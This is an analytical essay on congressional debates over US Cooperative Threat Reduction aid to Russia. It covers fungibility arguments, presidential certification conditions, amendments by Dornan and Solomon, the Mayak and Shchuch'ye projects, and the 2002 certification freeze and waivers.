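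The follow-up, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), compared the Defense Department's claims about CTR with the dates of Russia's dismantlement work. The department had told GAO that CTR had contributed to the elimination of about 630 launchers and bombers since the Soviet collapse. But Russian officials said they had eliminated more than 400 by July 1994, and the first American dismantlement equipment did not reach Russia until September. By April 1995 Russia had removed enough launchers to meet the START I limit for 2001. The department also said that Russia was "today" cutting up bombers with American guillotine shears, but GAO found that the Russians had not yet used the shears and did not expect to before July.

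GAO concluded that the aid had had limited material impact, by which it meant the aid's actual use to destroy, secure or convert something, not its political influence. The Defense and State departments objected that the promise of aid had helped persuade governments to disarm in the first place, and GAO did not dispute that the programme had a political side. The objection has some force for Ukraine, which lacked Russia's resources and told GAO that it could not continue without help, but less for Russia, which had its own treaty obligations and decades of practice. GAO asked the department to show how many systems the equipment itself had helped to eliminate, and officials eventually said that this might be impossible to determine.

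Solomon could fairly use these findings to show that Russia was willing to spend its own money on launchers, so D0 was well above zero. But he went beyond GAO's findings when he told the House that Russia was building new silos "with our money". He also said that Russia had not destroyed a single warhead. Russian officials claimed to be dismantling 2,000 to 3,000 a year, but the United States had not verified this. If the claim was true, it is further evidence that Russia would pay to disarm, because it had refused American help with dismantling warheads.

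The aid's late arrival also weakens the critics' argument. By March 1995, CTR had carried out $56 million worth of dismantlement work in Russia. Even if each dollar had saved Russia a dollar of its own spending, the total would have been about 1 per cent of the $5 billion that Solomon said Russia had spent in Chechnya.

### Faster cuts and a shrinking budget

The stronger argument for the aid to Russia was that it would speed up the work. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Clinton administration argued American help made the process safer and quicker. *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (Newman 2001) quotes the Defense Department's claim that Russia would reach the START levels "earlier than Russia could achieve unassisted." The department estimated that the program would help Russia meet its obligations under both treaties by 2001, two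 years ahead of schedule.

Some evidence pointed to real bottlenecks. Russia had thousands of tons of liquid rocket fuel to move and destroy, and for the first time it had to dispose of large quantities of solid fuel. Russian officials told GAO that trouble with fuel had forced them to stop dismantling SS-18s in Kazakhstan for three months. The officials had an interest in describing their difficulties to the people who were paying, but a stoppage is more persuasive than a general complaint about strained resources.

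Timing complicates the formula, because D0 falls at a particular time. Suppose Russia would have spent $100 million on destroying a group of missiles in 2002, and the United States pays to destroy them in 1999. Russia saves nothing in 1999 and $100 million in 2002. The aid has freed Russian money, as the critics say, but it has also removed the missiles three years early, as the supporters say. Whether that is worth the price depends on how dangerous the missiles would have been in those three years. Lugar had made much the same argument in 1991.

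Hunter's point that the United States had never agreed to pay was also weaker for START II, because that treaty's timetable allowed for American funding. The two countries were to reach the limits by 2003, or by the end of 2000 if the United States helped finance Russia's dismantlement. Russia had not yet ratified the treaty, however.

Hamilton told the House that the critics had overlooked the fall in Russia's defence budget. He said it had dropped by 20 per cent in the past year, to 45 per cent of its 1992 level. He also put it at less than 20 per cent of its 1988 peak, but that comparison overstates the fall because the 1988 figure was for the whole Soviet Union. A 20 per cent cut to a budget of $7.5 billion would be $1.5 billion, five times the largest freed sum in the table.

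The collapse supports Murtha's argument for the years after 1995, but it does not support his claim about the years before. A ministry short of money for its own troops is likely to postpone scrapping old missiles, especially once it has met its first treaty limit. The less it would have spent on scrapping them, the less money the aid can free.

A critic could answer that a poor ministry gets more use out of every dollar it saves. Gilman correctly noted that Russia was modernising its weapons despite a shortage of funds, but this partly weakens his case. If Russia protected its new missiles while it cut almost everything else, it would probably have paid for them with or without American aid. The money that the aid freed would have gone to whatever Russia was about to cut next, which could as easily have been wages or fuel as a submarine. Economists who study aid to schools or roads check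 whether a government's own spending on them falls as the aid arrives, but neither side offered the year-by-year Russian budget figures needed to settle the question this way.

### What Russia was modernising

Dellums did not deny that Russia was building new weapons, but he asked why the United States was modernising its own, and said that both countries were doing so for safety and reliability within treaty limits. He dismissed the point about fungibility: "Big deal. We had to come to Congress to learn that." He also said that if the Russians were the bad guys, as the critics believed, theirs were exactly the weapons Americans should want to help dismantle.

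He seems to have been wrong to call Hyde's missile sea-based. Hyde had described it as an intercontinental ballistic missile that would replace the SS-18, and that term normally means a land-based missile. But the change from SS-18s to newer missiles was less alarming than Hyde thought. START II would ban land-based missiles with more than one warhead, and as Newman points out, this encouraged Russia to deploy more SS-25s, which carry one each. John Spratt, a South Carolina Democrat, told the House that the 32 SS-18s already eliminated had carried 320 warheads. If Russia replaced each of them with a single-warhead missile, the replacements would carry 288 fewer warheads.

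Dellums's argument is fairly strong for long-range missiles, because the treaties capped how many Russia could deploy. Extra money could buy newer weapons more easily than it could buy more of them. But the argument depends on Russia respecting the limits, and the stricter START II limits were not yet in force. It also leaves out much of what worried Hunter. No START limit applied to the bunker at Yamantau, and Hunter believed that Russia was developing biological weapons even though an international convention already banned them. If he was right, a treaty limit offered little protection against the misuse of freed money.

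### How much displacement was there in dismantlement?

Aid for dismantling launchers could have freed less Russian money than the House debate implied. The Pentagon's plans for fiscal 1996 and 1997 included $95 million to speed up the dismantlement of Russian missiles, submarines and bombers, and it was considering about $145 million more. If it had spent all of this in those two years, the total would have been about $120 million a year, or 1.6 per cent of a $7.5 billion Russian defence budget. Russia would have saved that much only if every dollar of aid replaced a dollar of its own. The actual saving was probably well below that, because American work cost more and Russia would have delayed or skipped some of the work.

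American money probably did replace some Russian spending on launchers, as critics argued and some supporters denied. But the amount it freed was too small to explain how Russia paid for the war in Chechnya or its new submarines.

Chemical weapons were a different case. Russia had declared a stockpile of 40,000 metric tons and lacked the technical means to destroy it safely. American officials told GAO in 1994 that Russia would probably give paying for the work a low priority. Russian estimates put the total cost at $5 billion to $10 billion, and some Russians expected foreign donors to cover 35 to 50 per cent of it. In March 1995 Russia created a separate budget line of about $21 million for the work. At that rate, paying the lower estimate would have taken more than 200 years.

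Russia might have increased the budget later, and it may have kept it low partly because it expected foreign donors to pay. But Russia had committed so little money that American aid for the chemical weapons project could not have freed much. The House still doubted this project more than the work on missiles, where aid was more likely to free Russian funds, because many members thought chemical weapons were less of a threat to the United States.

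### Guarding plutonium and uranium

American money probably displaced the least Russian spending in the security of nuclear material, because Russia had inherited no large programme of modern locks, sensors and accounting to replace. The Soviet Union had relied on closed sites, guards and fear of the state to protect its plutonium and enriched uranium. It never built a national system for keeping track of them, and American officials told GAO that its methods were 20 years behind those of the United States.

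Russian officials also gave securing weapons and materials a lower priority than the United States did, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the United States would have liked to spend more on it. The atomic energy ministry refused to open many of its sites, but that is imperfect evidence of how much it would have spent on security itself. It may have been protecting its secrets, and might have valued better security without American visitors. Still, START I set Russia a deadline for cutting launchers but none for guarding materials. With no treaty obligation and little enthusiasm at home, Russia would probably have spent little of its own money on security for some years.

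The fissile material storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, was an exception, because American help there could have replaced Russian money. Russian officials called storage their highest priority for CTR, and they had long planned two facilities, of which Mayak was the first, that could each hold 50,000 containers. A Russian study put the cost of the Mayak facility at about $677 million. The Pentagon would have set aside $171 million of that if Congress approved its latest request. American agencies could not confirm that Russia was short of storage, and some believed that the defence ministry already had enough space. But Russia had trouble paying its share, so it is uncertain whether it could have built the facility without help.

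The comparison between storage and accounting suggests that aid is least likely to free money when the recipient cares little about the task, but such a recipient is also unlikely to look after the equipment. In 2000, GAO testified that it was a major question whether Russia would ever pay its agreed share of the costs, or be able to run and maintain what the United States had provided. For material security, this was a more serious worry than new Russian missiles, because a broken sensor that nobody replaced would leave the plutonium no safer, even if the aid had freed no money for Moscow.

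Solomon's amendment would have held back CTR funds for guarding Russian warheads and materials as well as funds for cutting up missiles. But his argument that the aid freed Russian money for new weapons was much weaker for guarding warheads and materials than for cutting up missiles.

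## What did Congress require the president to certify?

Opponents who could not stop CTR tried to set terms for it. The 1991 law already contained six conditions, but Wallop had warned that presidents would find them easy to satisfy. Over the next decade critics tried to tighten these conditions and add new ones, including some that had little to do with securing weapons, such as whether Russia was giving intelligence to Cuba. Congress rejected or softened the broadest proposals but was more willing to set conditions on individual projects.

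### Six commitments

Each year the president had to certify that a recipient country was committed to six things, which the Congressional Research Service summarises as:

1. making a substantial investment of its own resources in dismantling or destroying its weapons;
2. forgoing any military modernisation that exceeded legitimate defence needs or was meant to replace destroyed weapons of mass destruction;
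3. forgoing the use of material and parts from destroyed nuclear weapons in new ones;
4. helping the United States verify any destruction that American money paid for;
5. complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
6. observing internationally recognised human rights, including the protection of minorities.

Congress re-enacted the conditions in 1993. That version, printed in the U.S. Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate cooperative threat reduction* (2004), applied the first condition only to countries with a treaty or other obligation to destroy weapons. Congress repealed the list in December 2014, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Funding for fiscal year 1994*.

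The president had to certify that a country met all six points before releasing any money for it. In January 1994 President Clinton delegated the certification to the secretary of state, and the defence secretary could not act in a country until the secretary of state had certified it. This put the decision with the State Department, which managed relations with Moscow and had good reason to avoid a public finding that Russia was breaking its commitments.

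The phrase "committed to", which Wallop had found too loose, let a president certify Russia based on what its leaders said they intended to do. Supporters of CTR pointed out that the United States and Russia often questioned each other's compliance, and that most of the disputes were not central to the treaties. If the law had required perfect compliance, a minor dispute could have stopped the destruction of Russia's largest missiles. The looser wording avoided that risk, but it also let a president overlook serious violations.

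The U.S. Congress' *FY96 National Defense Authorization Act* (1996) partly closed this gap. It required a president who certified a country under the 1991 law to state also whether the country was "in fact carrying out" each of the six commitments. The negotiators' summary in the U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on the FY96 National Defense Authorization Act* (1996) made this sound like a requirement that recipients meet the conditions, but the enacted text was weaker. A president could report that Russia was breaking a commitment, certify that it was still committed, and spend the money, though the report might embarrass him.

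### How Clinton certified Russia

The Clinton administration certified Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan every year through fiscal 1997. The arms control condition was the hardest to defend for Russia. The administration admitted that Russian activities raised questions under the Biological Weapons Convention and under two agreements with the United States on chemical weapons. It certified Russia anyway, citing the steps Russia had taken under START I and President Boris Yeltsin's public and private statements that he would resolve those questions.

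The progress on START I was real but concerned a different treaty. The value of Yeltsin's promises about biological weapons depended on whether he controlled the people working on them. Robert Dornan, a California Republican, raised this problem, perhaps unintentionally, in a speech in the Congressional Record (1995), when he read out a Washington Post account of testimony by Robert Gates, a former CIA director. According to Gates, the CIA believed that the Russian military was working on illegal biological weapons without the knowledge of Russia's civilian leaders. If that was true, Yeltsin could have been sincere, and the certification technically correct, while the work continued.

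The condition on reusing nuclear material was also difficult because the United States lacked the facts to judge it. The administration cited Russia's agreement to sell the United States 500 metric tons of uranium from nuclear weapons. Critics replied that this was a small part of what the Soviet Union had produced, and that nobody in Washington knew what was happening to the rest. For plutonium, the administration argued that Russia would not have asked for help with a long-term store if it planned to put the material into new weapons. Russian officials had said that they did not need such a store while they were reusing plutonium. The inference was sensible, but the United States could not confirm it because it did not know how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made.

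On modernisation, critics pointed to the bunker at Yamantau and to the SS-27, a single-warhead missile developed from the SS-25. The administration said the bunker seemed misplaced in an economic crisis but was not a threat at the time. It also said the new missile broke no treaty and the United States preferred Russia to have single-warhead missiles.

That was a good reason not to worry much about the SS-27 but a weaker one for certifying Russia, because the law required a commitment not to replace destroyed weapons, even if a treaty allowed it. A Russian military spokesman had said that 90 of the 154 silos for the old SS-18s would house the new missile, and putting a new nuclear missile in a destroyed one's silo is replacement in the ordinary sense of the word.

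The spokesman's figures come from Souder (1995), in *American Foreign Policy Council Report Poses Questions*. Mark Souder, an Indiana Republican, had put into the Record a set of papers by the American Foreign Policy Council, a group critical of the programme. The council claimed that Russia was failing all six conditions, but its evidence was uneven. On human rights, it cited 35,000 dead in Chechnya, political murders and the intimidation of journalists. It also argued that because Russia had not agreed to inspections, the United States "must assume" that Russia would reuse warhead material, which treats a lack of evidence as proof. The council complained too that Americans could not inspect the destruction of Russian warheads, but the condition on verification covered only destruction that the United States paid for, and Russia was dismantling its warheads without American help.

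The group also wrongly said that the law let a president set the conditions aside if he thought the aid was in the national interest. The 1993 act required him both to certify the six commitments and to find that a project served American security. The group's larger mistake was to judge Russia by what it was doing rather than by what it was committed to doing. Even if the group had been right on all six points, Clinton could still have certified that Russia was committed to doing better.

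### Why Belarus lost its certification

For fiscal 1998, the administration withdrew the certification of Belarus, one of the four original recipients, because of what the Congressional Research Service calls a pattern of human rights abuses. It also said it would certify all the other former Soviet republics except Tajikistan, mainly so they could take part in military visits and contacts.

The decision shows that the human rights condition could have consequences, but it is hard to reconcile with the certification of Russia by Clinton's officials through the war in Chechnya. One difference is that the United States had less to lose by refusing Belarus, a small recipient where Perry had expected the last warheads to be gone by the end of 1996. By May 2003 CTR had spent $68 million in Belarus and $1.7 billion in Russia, so refusing Russia would have stopped the main part of the programme.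 The administration may have had other reasons to distinguish the two countries, but the law did not require it to explain why it judged Russia, and not Belarus, to be committed to human rights.

### The Dornan amendment and the conference

Dornan's speech on 13 June 1995 supported his own amendment to the defence authorization bill for fiscal 1996. The amendment would have barred all CTR spending on Russia until the president certified that Russia had ended its offensive biological weapons programme. It left out the words "committed to", so a Russian commitment to end the programme would not have been enough.

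Dornan relied on press reports about Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who had defected from the Soviet organisation Biopreparat. Pasechnik had described some 400 scientists genetically engineering germ weapons, including a "super plague" that could kill half the people in a large city within a week. Dornan said that his amendment would only put a condition on the aid, not stop or reduce it. The House passed the amendment the same day by 244 votes to 180 (The Moscow Times, *U.S. House Passes Provisional Russia Aid Cut*). Opponents said that it would cut off the aid, because Russia had been slow to dismantle its biological and chemical programmes. They credited the aid with helping to remove 2,800 warheads from missiles.

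The opponents were probably right about the immediate effect, and Dornan's own evidence supported them. If Russia had hundreds of scientists developing germ weapons, no president could honestly certify that the programme had ended, and funding for dismantling missiles would have stopped at once. Funding would have resumed only if the prospect of losing the money persuaded Russia to end the programme and the United States could confirm that it had.

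The Senate's much milder version held back $50 million until the president certified that Russia was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. The total was $200 million in the House bill and $365 million in the Senate's. The conference committee settled on $300 million and held back $60 million of it, all from the $73 million set aside for planning a chemical weapons destruction plant in Russia. Work on missiles and warhead security could therefore continue even if the president did not certify Russia's compliance.

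The final act gave the president two ways to release the $60 million. He could certify three things:

- Russia was complying with the convention;
- it had agreed on procedures for American and British visits to its military biological sites;
- visits to the four sites that it had declared had taken place.

The president could instead certify that he was unable to certify all of this. The $60 million would then go to eliminating missiles and nuclear infrastructure in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus rather than to the plant.

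This solved a problem in Dornan's version. Under his amendment, a president who told the truth about Russian germ weapons would have had to shut down the programme in Russia, which would have given him a strong reason not to be candid. Under the final act he could admit that Russia was not complying, and all the money would still go to destroying weapons somewhere. But it also removed most of the pressure on Russia, which could lose at most $60 million for a project it considered a low priority.

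The negotiators also tried to define "committed to" for another treaty. Russia had told its partners that it would exceed the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty's limits on tanks and other equipment in its northern and southern border regions. The conference report said the president would be in a position to certify Russia only if Russia agreed to a revised limit that NATO endorsed, made substantial progress in withdrawing any excess equipment by May 1996, fulfilled its promised cuts elsewhere, and accepted more inspections. Certification would then have depended on Russia's conduct rather than its intentions. But these conditions appeared in the negotiators' explanation, not in the act, and Clinton certified Russia again for fiscal 1997.

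### Solomon's ten conditions

On 15 May 1996, during the debate on the bill for fiscal 1997, Solomon offered the broadest set of conditions. He complained that the existing ones were vague. In his view, the Russians were either complying with arms control agreements or they were not, and "we all know that they are not." His amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, would have barred any new CTR commitments in Russia or Belarus until the president certified all of the following:

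1. Russia was complying with all arms control agreements.
2. It was not developing offensive chemical or biological weapons.
3. It had stopped all construction and operations at Yamantau Mountain.
4. It was not modernising its nuclear arsenal.
5. It had ended all offensive military operations in Chechnya.
6. It was making continual progress in withdrawing its troops from Moldova under a 1994 agreement, and was giving no military help to forces in the country's Transdniestra region.
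7. Its troops in Kaliningrad were respecting the territory of Lithuania and other neighbours.
8. Its activities in other former Soviet states were not an attempt to diminish their sovereignty.
9. It was giving Cuba no intelligence and no help with the signals intelligence station at Lourdes.
10. It was not supplying Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Cuba or any other state that the US listed as a sponsor of terrorism with goods or technology that could help them acquire advanced weapons.

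The amendment applied to money for any fiscal year and gave the president no way to spend it without the certification. All ten conditions were about Russia, so the amendment would also have punished Belarus for things it did not control. Spratt told the House that the coming year's money would help destroy ten mobile launch pads in Belarus. Under Solomon's amendment, that work could have depended on what Russian troops did in Moldova.

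Spratt said the amendment only "purports to condition" the aid and would really stop it entirely. Gene Taylor, a Mississippi Democrat, said he had supported Solomon's amendment in the past but would vote against it until Solomon fixed the terms that he knew the Russians would not meet. Solomon had said that Russia was engaged in all of the activities he described, so by his own account the president could not honestly have signed the certificate.

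The condition on Cuba shows the difficulty well, though nobody in the debate singled it out. To certify it, a president would have had to know that no Russian agency was passing even trivial information to Cuban intelligence. Intelligence services keep such exchanges secret, so American agencies could hardly establish that none had taken place. The condition on other former Soviet states required a judgment about Russia's motives as well as its actions. The condition on modernisation would have ruled out even the single-warhead missiles that the United States preferred.

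Requiring all ten conditions at once made certification even less likely. If a president had an 80 per cent chance of being able to certify each condition, and the chances were independent, he would have only about an 11 per cent chance of being able to certify all ten. The real chances were not independent, since a friendlier Russian government might have changed several policies together, but some of the ten started well below 80 per cent. The all-or-nothing rule also gave Russia little reason to improve gradually. If it had ended the war in Chechnya and withdrawn from Moldova but kept helping the station at Lourdes, it would have received no more aid than if it had changed nothing.

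Hunter replied that the Russians needed to "have their feet held to the fire," but he did not expect the ten conditions to survive intact. He told the House that some Nunn-Lugar money would still be available in the end and that the amendment would start the process. Solomon agreed that after the House passed the amendment, negotiators could meet with the Senate and pick out the most important conditions.

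This was a realistic account of how Congress worked, since the conference committee had cut Dornan's ban down to $60 million only four months earlier. But it meant that members would be voting for terms that even the sponsors did not expect to become law, and relying on the Senate to remove the harmful ones. Richard Gephardt of Missouri, the Democratic leader, also worried about the timing. Russians would vote in a presidential election the following month, and he did not want the House to announce a retreat from joint disarmament while they were deciding whether to return to communism.

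Several opponents of the amendment shared Solomon's complaints about Russia. Nita Lowey, a New York Democrat, said she too wanted to stop Russian help for Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Jane Harman, a California Democrat, wanted the United States to raise such issues directly with the Russians, without cutting a programme that benefited Americans most.

The chairman judged that Solomon had won the initial voice vote. Dellums asked for a recorded vote, and the House rejected the amendment by 202 votes to 220, with 11 members not voting. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican, voted no. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, he had called for hearings after reports that the aid was paying for new Russian weapons.

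The same House that had supported Dornan's amendment by 64 votes rejected Solomon's by 18. Dellums called the new amendment "qualitatively different, more dangerous" than Dornan's. The obvious difference is that Dornan had made one demand, about a weapon of mass destruction, while Solomon made ten, on subjects including a bunker and a spy station. But amendments with a single demand could fail too. In the debate on the fiscal 1998 bill, Solomon and Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, tried to link the aid to Russia's planned sale of short-range missiles to China, and lost by only nine votes.

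| Proposal | Bill | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dornan | Fiscal 1996 | Russia has ended its biological weapons programme | House passed it 244–180; conference reduced it to a hold on $60 million |
| Solomon | Fiscal 1997 | Ten points on Russian conduct | House rejected it 202–220 |
| Rohrabacher and Solomon | Fiscal 1998 | Planned missile sale to China | House rejected it 206–215 |
| Kyl | Fiscal 1998 | Russia and the US have resolved all disputes under two chemical weapons agreements | Final act required "substantial progress" |

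In the Senate, Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, proposed withholding all CTR money from Russia until the two countries had settled every compliance question under the agreements. The administration objected that destroying Russian chemical weapons was in America's interest and that Russia was committed to complying.

### The Mayak plutonium store

Congress was more willing to accept conditions that concerned a particular project. One such condition, for fiscal 1998, was that Russia must agree to share the cost of START II projects. The House committee behind it worried about Russia's new missiles as well as its willingness to pay, but the condition did not require Russia to cancel a missile, and it did not apply to work under START I.

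The storage facility at Mayak attracted more conditions than most projects. In 1993 Congress barred spending on its construction until the president certified that Russia was committed to ending the separation of weapon-grade plutonium from spent fuel, and was taking all practical steps to do so. Congress set this condition because a store for old plutonium does less good if its owner is still making more. The condition required both a commitment and action, which none of the six general conditions did.

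For fiscal 1998 Congress added two requirements for spending that year's CTR money on Mayak. The first was an agreement on the total cost to the United States. The administration had planned to pay no more than $275 million, but Russia had not accepted that limit. The second was a transparency agreement that would let Americans monitor the amount and type of material in the building.

Neither requirement fully achieved its purpose. By May 2003 the Defense Department had spent about $279 million on the facility, excluding design, and had committed $336 million, well above the planned limit. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2003 that the transparency talks had still not produced an acceptable agreement. The conditions had limited force partly because they applied only to money for fiscal 1998, and Congress had provided money for Mayak in other years.

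In 1999 GAO reported that the United States lacked clear assurances that the store would hold material from weapons that had threatened the country. Congress then refused to fund a second wing until the defence secretary certified that Russia needed the space and had signed a verifiable agreement that the material came from weapons. In the act for fiscal 2002, Congress barred the use of CTR money for the second wing, and in December 2002 it repeated the ban for all fiscal years.

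The programme aimed both to protect plutonium from thieves and to make it harder for Russia to rebuild its arsenal. Secure storage protects plutonium from theft whatever its source, but the origin matters a great deal for the second aim, because storing plutonium that Russia would never have used does little to limit its arsenal. This made the condition reasonable, but the store would still have had some value even if the condition had not been met.

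### The Shchuch'ye chemical weapons plant

Congress changed the conditions on the plant at Shchuch'ye, intended to destroy Russia's nerve agents, almost every year. The Senate usually supported the project, but the House National Security Committee said in 1998 that Russian chemical weapons were more of an environmental problem than a threat to American security.

| Fiscal year | Terms |
|---|---|
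| 1996 | Half the planning money held until the president certified a joint study of the technology, progress on a Russian destruction plan, and progress on compliance disputes |
| 1999 | No spending until the president certified Russian progress and a full declaration of its chemical weapons, or certified that stopping the work could harm US security |
| 2000 and 2001 | No money for construction |
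| 2002 | $50 million for chemical weapons destruction, including $35 million for building the plant |
| 2003 | $50 million; up to $83.6 million more if Russia fully disclosed its stockpile |
| 2004 | $200.3 million, with no restriction on the US contribution |

The ban for fiscal 2000 followed the same report, in which the GAO questioned the plant's cost and its value in stopping the spread of weapons. The House wanted to spend money on better security at existing chemical storage sites instead. This was more consistent than refusing to help, because a guarded shell is less likely to reach a terrorist even if nobody destroys it. In 2000 the Senate committee tried to replace the ban with conditions, including a Russian commitment to spend at least $25 million a year on building and running the plant. The House won, and the ban stayed for another year.

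Congress amended the ban in December 2001. Under the amended version, work could go ahead once the defence secretary certified six points:

- Russia had given full and accurate information about the size of its stockpile;
- it was committing a minimum sum of its own each year;
- it had a practical plan for destroying its nerve agents;
- it had passed a law to destroy all of them at a single site;
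- it had agreed to destroy or convert its production plants at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk;
- other countries had shown that they would pay for the roads, power and other infrastructure around the plant.

Most of these points were about whether the plant would work. A plant at one site is of limited use if the law doesn't allow Russia to bring the nerve agents there, and nobody can plan its capacity properly without knowing how much there is to destroy. But the last point made the project depend on other governments as well as Russia. The demand for full disclosure was so hard to meet that President George W. Bush later waived the conditions.

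### Should the aid have depended on Russia's wider conduct?

Dellums did not dispute that Solomon's concerns were legitimate, but he said that pursuing them through CTR "cuts off our noses to spite our face." Supporters of linkage thought the United States could discourage Russian policies it disliked by threatening to withdraw the aid. Whether such a threat could work depended mainly on how much Russia valued the aid.

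The leverage would probably have been weak. By Solomon's figures, the war in Chechnya had cost Russia 25 times its yearly share of CTR. A government willing to spend that much on a war was unlikely to end it to keep a much smaller amount of aid, particularly when the aid came as cranes and contractors rather than cash. Opponents of linkage said Russia would probably forgo the aid if it thought its security was at stake. They also thought that if Russia had to choose between building new missiles and getting American help with old ones, it would build the new ones and leave the old ones in place.

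Hunter and Solomon could reply that the aid was worth more to Russia than this implied, because it freed Russian money. That reply is consistent, since a country will miss aid that saves it money. But the threat to withhold aid would then have been strongest for dismantling launchers, where the aid probably freed more money, and weakest for guarding plutonium. Withholding money for better locks and sensors would have put little pressure on Moscow and left the material easier to steal.

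The best evidence that linkage could work comes from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In 1992 all three agreed to return their nuclear weapons to Russia, but each then began to question the commitment and worry about the cost of eliminating missiles and bases. The Clinton administration promised to help with the cost if they recommitted. All three approved START I, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and sent the warheads back. The administration had an interest in crediting its own offer, and the three governments may have had other reasons to agree. Still, the offer closely matched the demand, since the United States asked them to give up weapons and offered to help pay for doing so. It made no similar offer to help Russia with the cost of leaving Chechnya.

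Conditions also gave Congress some power over the administration, even where they gave it little over Moscow. A president who had to report whether Russia was keeping each commitment could not simply ignore Russia's germ weapons. This is a good reason to require honest reports, but not to stop the money when a report is bad, a distinction reflected in the final version of Dornan's amendment.

Conditions on a project's own results were easier to justify than conditions about Cuba or Moldova. If Russia would not let Americans see what was in the Mayak store, the United States had reason to doubt that it was getting what it had paid for, and it would lose less by stopping. But CTR could still be destroying missiles as Congress intended while Russia helped the station at Lourdes, so stopping over Lourdes would sacrifice a working project. Even a closely related condition could do harm. Congress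 held back money for Shchuch'ye because it doubted Russia's commitment to destroying its chemical weapons, which left the plant meant to destroy them without American money for construction.

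## What happened when a president would not certify Russia?

Clinton's last certification of Russia reached Congress on 20 January 2001, the day he left office, and it covered one year. George W. Bush did not renew it. After a review early in 2002, his administration concluded that it could not certify Russia's commitment to the agreements on chemical and biological weapons. No president had refused before, and the refusal stopped new CTR contracts in Russia. Bush could not waive the conditions because Congress had not given him the authority to do so.

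### The reasons for refusing

In *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance* (Bleek, 2002), a State Department official listed the administration's concerns. Russia had given Americans little access to its military biological facilities and might still be able to make biological agents. People from the old germ weapons programme held important defence posts, and Russia had not agreed to the high-level talks Washington wanted on the subject. The official also doubted that Russia had declared all its chemical weapons or produced a satisfactory plan for destroying them.

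According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, Bush based his refusal to certify Russia on the same information that Clinton had used to certify it. Elisa Harris, who had worked on non-proliferation at Clinton's National Security Council, told Bleek that all the relevant agencies had judged Yeltsin's government to be committed to its obligations. When Bleek asked the State Department official why the new administration disagreed, the official said only that it took the requirement and the concerns "very seriously."

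On 17 July, Joseph Biden, by then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, pressed Donald Rumsfeld about this. Rumsfeld said that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, could not honestly certify that Russia was complying with all arms control agreements. Biden answered that Powell only had to certify that Russia was committed to complying. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Congress Urges Urgent US Action on Russian CW Destruction* (2002), he accused the administration of changing the standard by wanting a guarantee that there was no violation, where earlier administrations had looked for evidence of one.

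Biden was right about the wording of the law, but Rumsfeld could have made a better argument, that a government gives some reason to doubt its commitment when it keeps foreigners out of its military laboratories and avoids talks about them, whatever the laboratories contain. Wallop had complained in 1991 that the phrase "committed to" would let presidents certify almost anything, but the phrase also left them free to refuse certification.

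### What stopped and what continued

Under the freeze, CTR, the science centres and the State Department's export control and border security projects could keep spending money they had already committed, but they could not commit more or start anything new. The Energy Department's programmes needed no certification, so most of the work of guarding Russian plutonium and uranium continued as before.

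The damage therefore grew with time. In the spring a State Department official told Bleek that the freeze had curtailed relatively few programmes, but that the number was "increasing daily as current contracts expire." By August, according to Digges (2002), a reporter for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, the projects waiting for money included:

- better security at ten Russian weapons sites;
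- training to make the guards at storage sites more reliable;
- the dismantlement of two missile submarines and 30 submarine-launched missiles;
- the dismantlement of an unstated number of SS-24 and SS-25 missiles;
- an American verification visit to the plutonium store at Mayak.

The refusal was awkward for Bush as well. In May he and Russian President Vladimir Putin agreed in Moscow to further warhead cuts. A government official told Digges that requests for decommissioning work were piling up at the Defense Department, which could not act on them.

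Bellona's articles are the most detailed record of the freeze, but some of their figures are doubtful. In April Digges put the affected Defense Department work at about $370 million in one passage and about $450 million in another. Congress had authorised $403 million for CTR in fiscal 2002, so the higher figure could be right only if it included money from earlier years.

Boyd (2002) reported in *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding* that Bush eventually released more than $300 million. Digges also wrote that the refusal shut down nearly a third of CTR's activities in Russia. That is possible, but the share must have changed from month to month as contracts ran out.

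### Two stoppages in one year

The administration would not certify Russia but still wanted the money spent, so on 21 March 2002 it asked Congress for authority to waive the conditions when doing so was important to national security. Jesse Helms, by then the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, appeared to favour the freeze. He wrote to Powell that it made no sense to help Russia meet its obligations while Moscow pursued illicit weapons "with freed-up Russian funds."

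Congress approved a temporary waiver in a supplemental spending bill, and Bush used it on 7 August. The waiver expired with the fiscal year on 30 September, so officials had less than eight weeks to commit the money. Digges later overstated this period as three months.

New work stopped again on 1 October. Digges reported that a longer waiver was in the defence authorization bill, but the bill was stuck and many members had left Washington to campaign for the November elections. Existing projects continued on money left over from fiscal 2002. Congressional sources told Digges that senior Pentagon officials opposed any waiver while Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, was telephoning members to ask for a permanent one.

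The Senate had voted for permanent authority and the House for something shorter. They settled on three years, according to *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction* (Kucia, 2002). The bill became law on 2 December. Digges called the compromise a re-certification every three years, but Bush still had to sign and justify a waiver each year before he could spend that year's money.

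If the first stoppage began when Clinton's certification ran out on 20 January, it lasted 199 days. The second lasted at least 62 days, until the new authority became law. Together they total more than eight and a half months, so Bellona's count of "nearly eight months" by mid-November was about right. The Congressional Research Service also says Russia went without certification for most of 2002.

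### The second lock on Shchuch'ye

The August waiver did not release money for the chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye. The plant had six conditions of its own, and when Congress allowed funding again for fiscal 2002, it left out the national security alternative it had offered for fiscal 1999. Up to $50 million for the plant therefore remained unavailable.

In October 2002 Congress granted a one-year waiver for the plant, but by then the general waiver had expired, so the plant still could not use its money. In January 2003 Bush signed the waiver that released the money.

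| Law | Conditions it dealt with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supplemental appropriations, August 2002 | General | Waiver until 30 September 2002 |
| Defence appropriations, October 2002 | Shchuch'ye | Waiver for one year |
| Defence authorization, December 2002 | General | Waivers for fiscal 2003 to 2005 |
| Defence authorization, fiscal 2004 and 2005 | Shchuch'ye | One more year each time |
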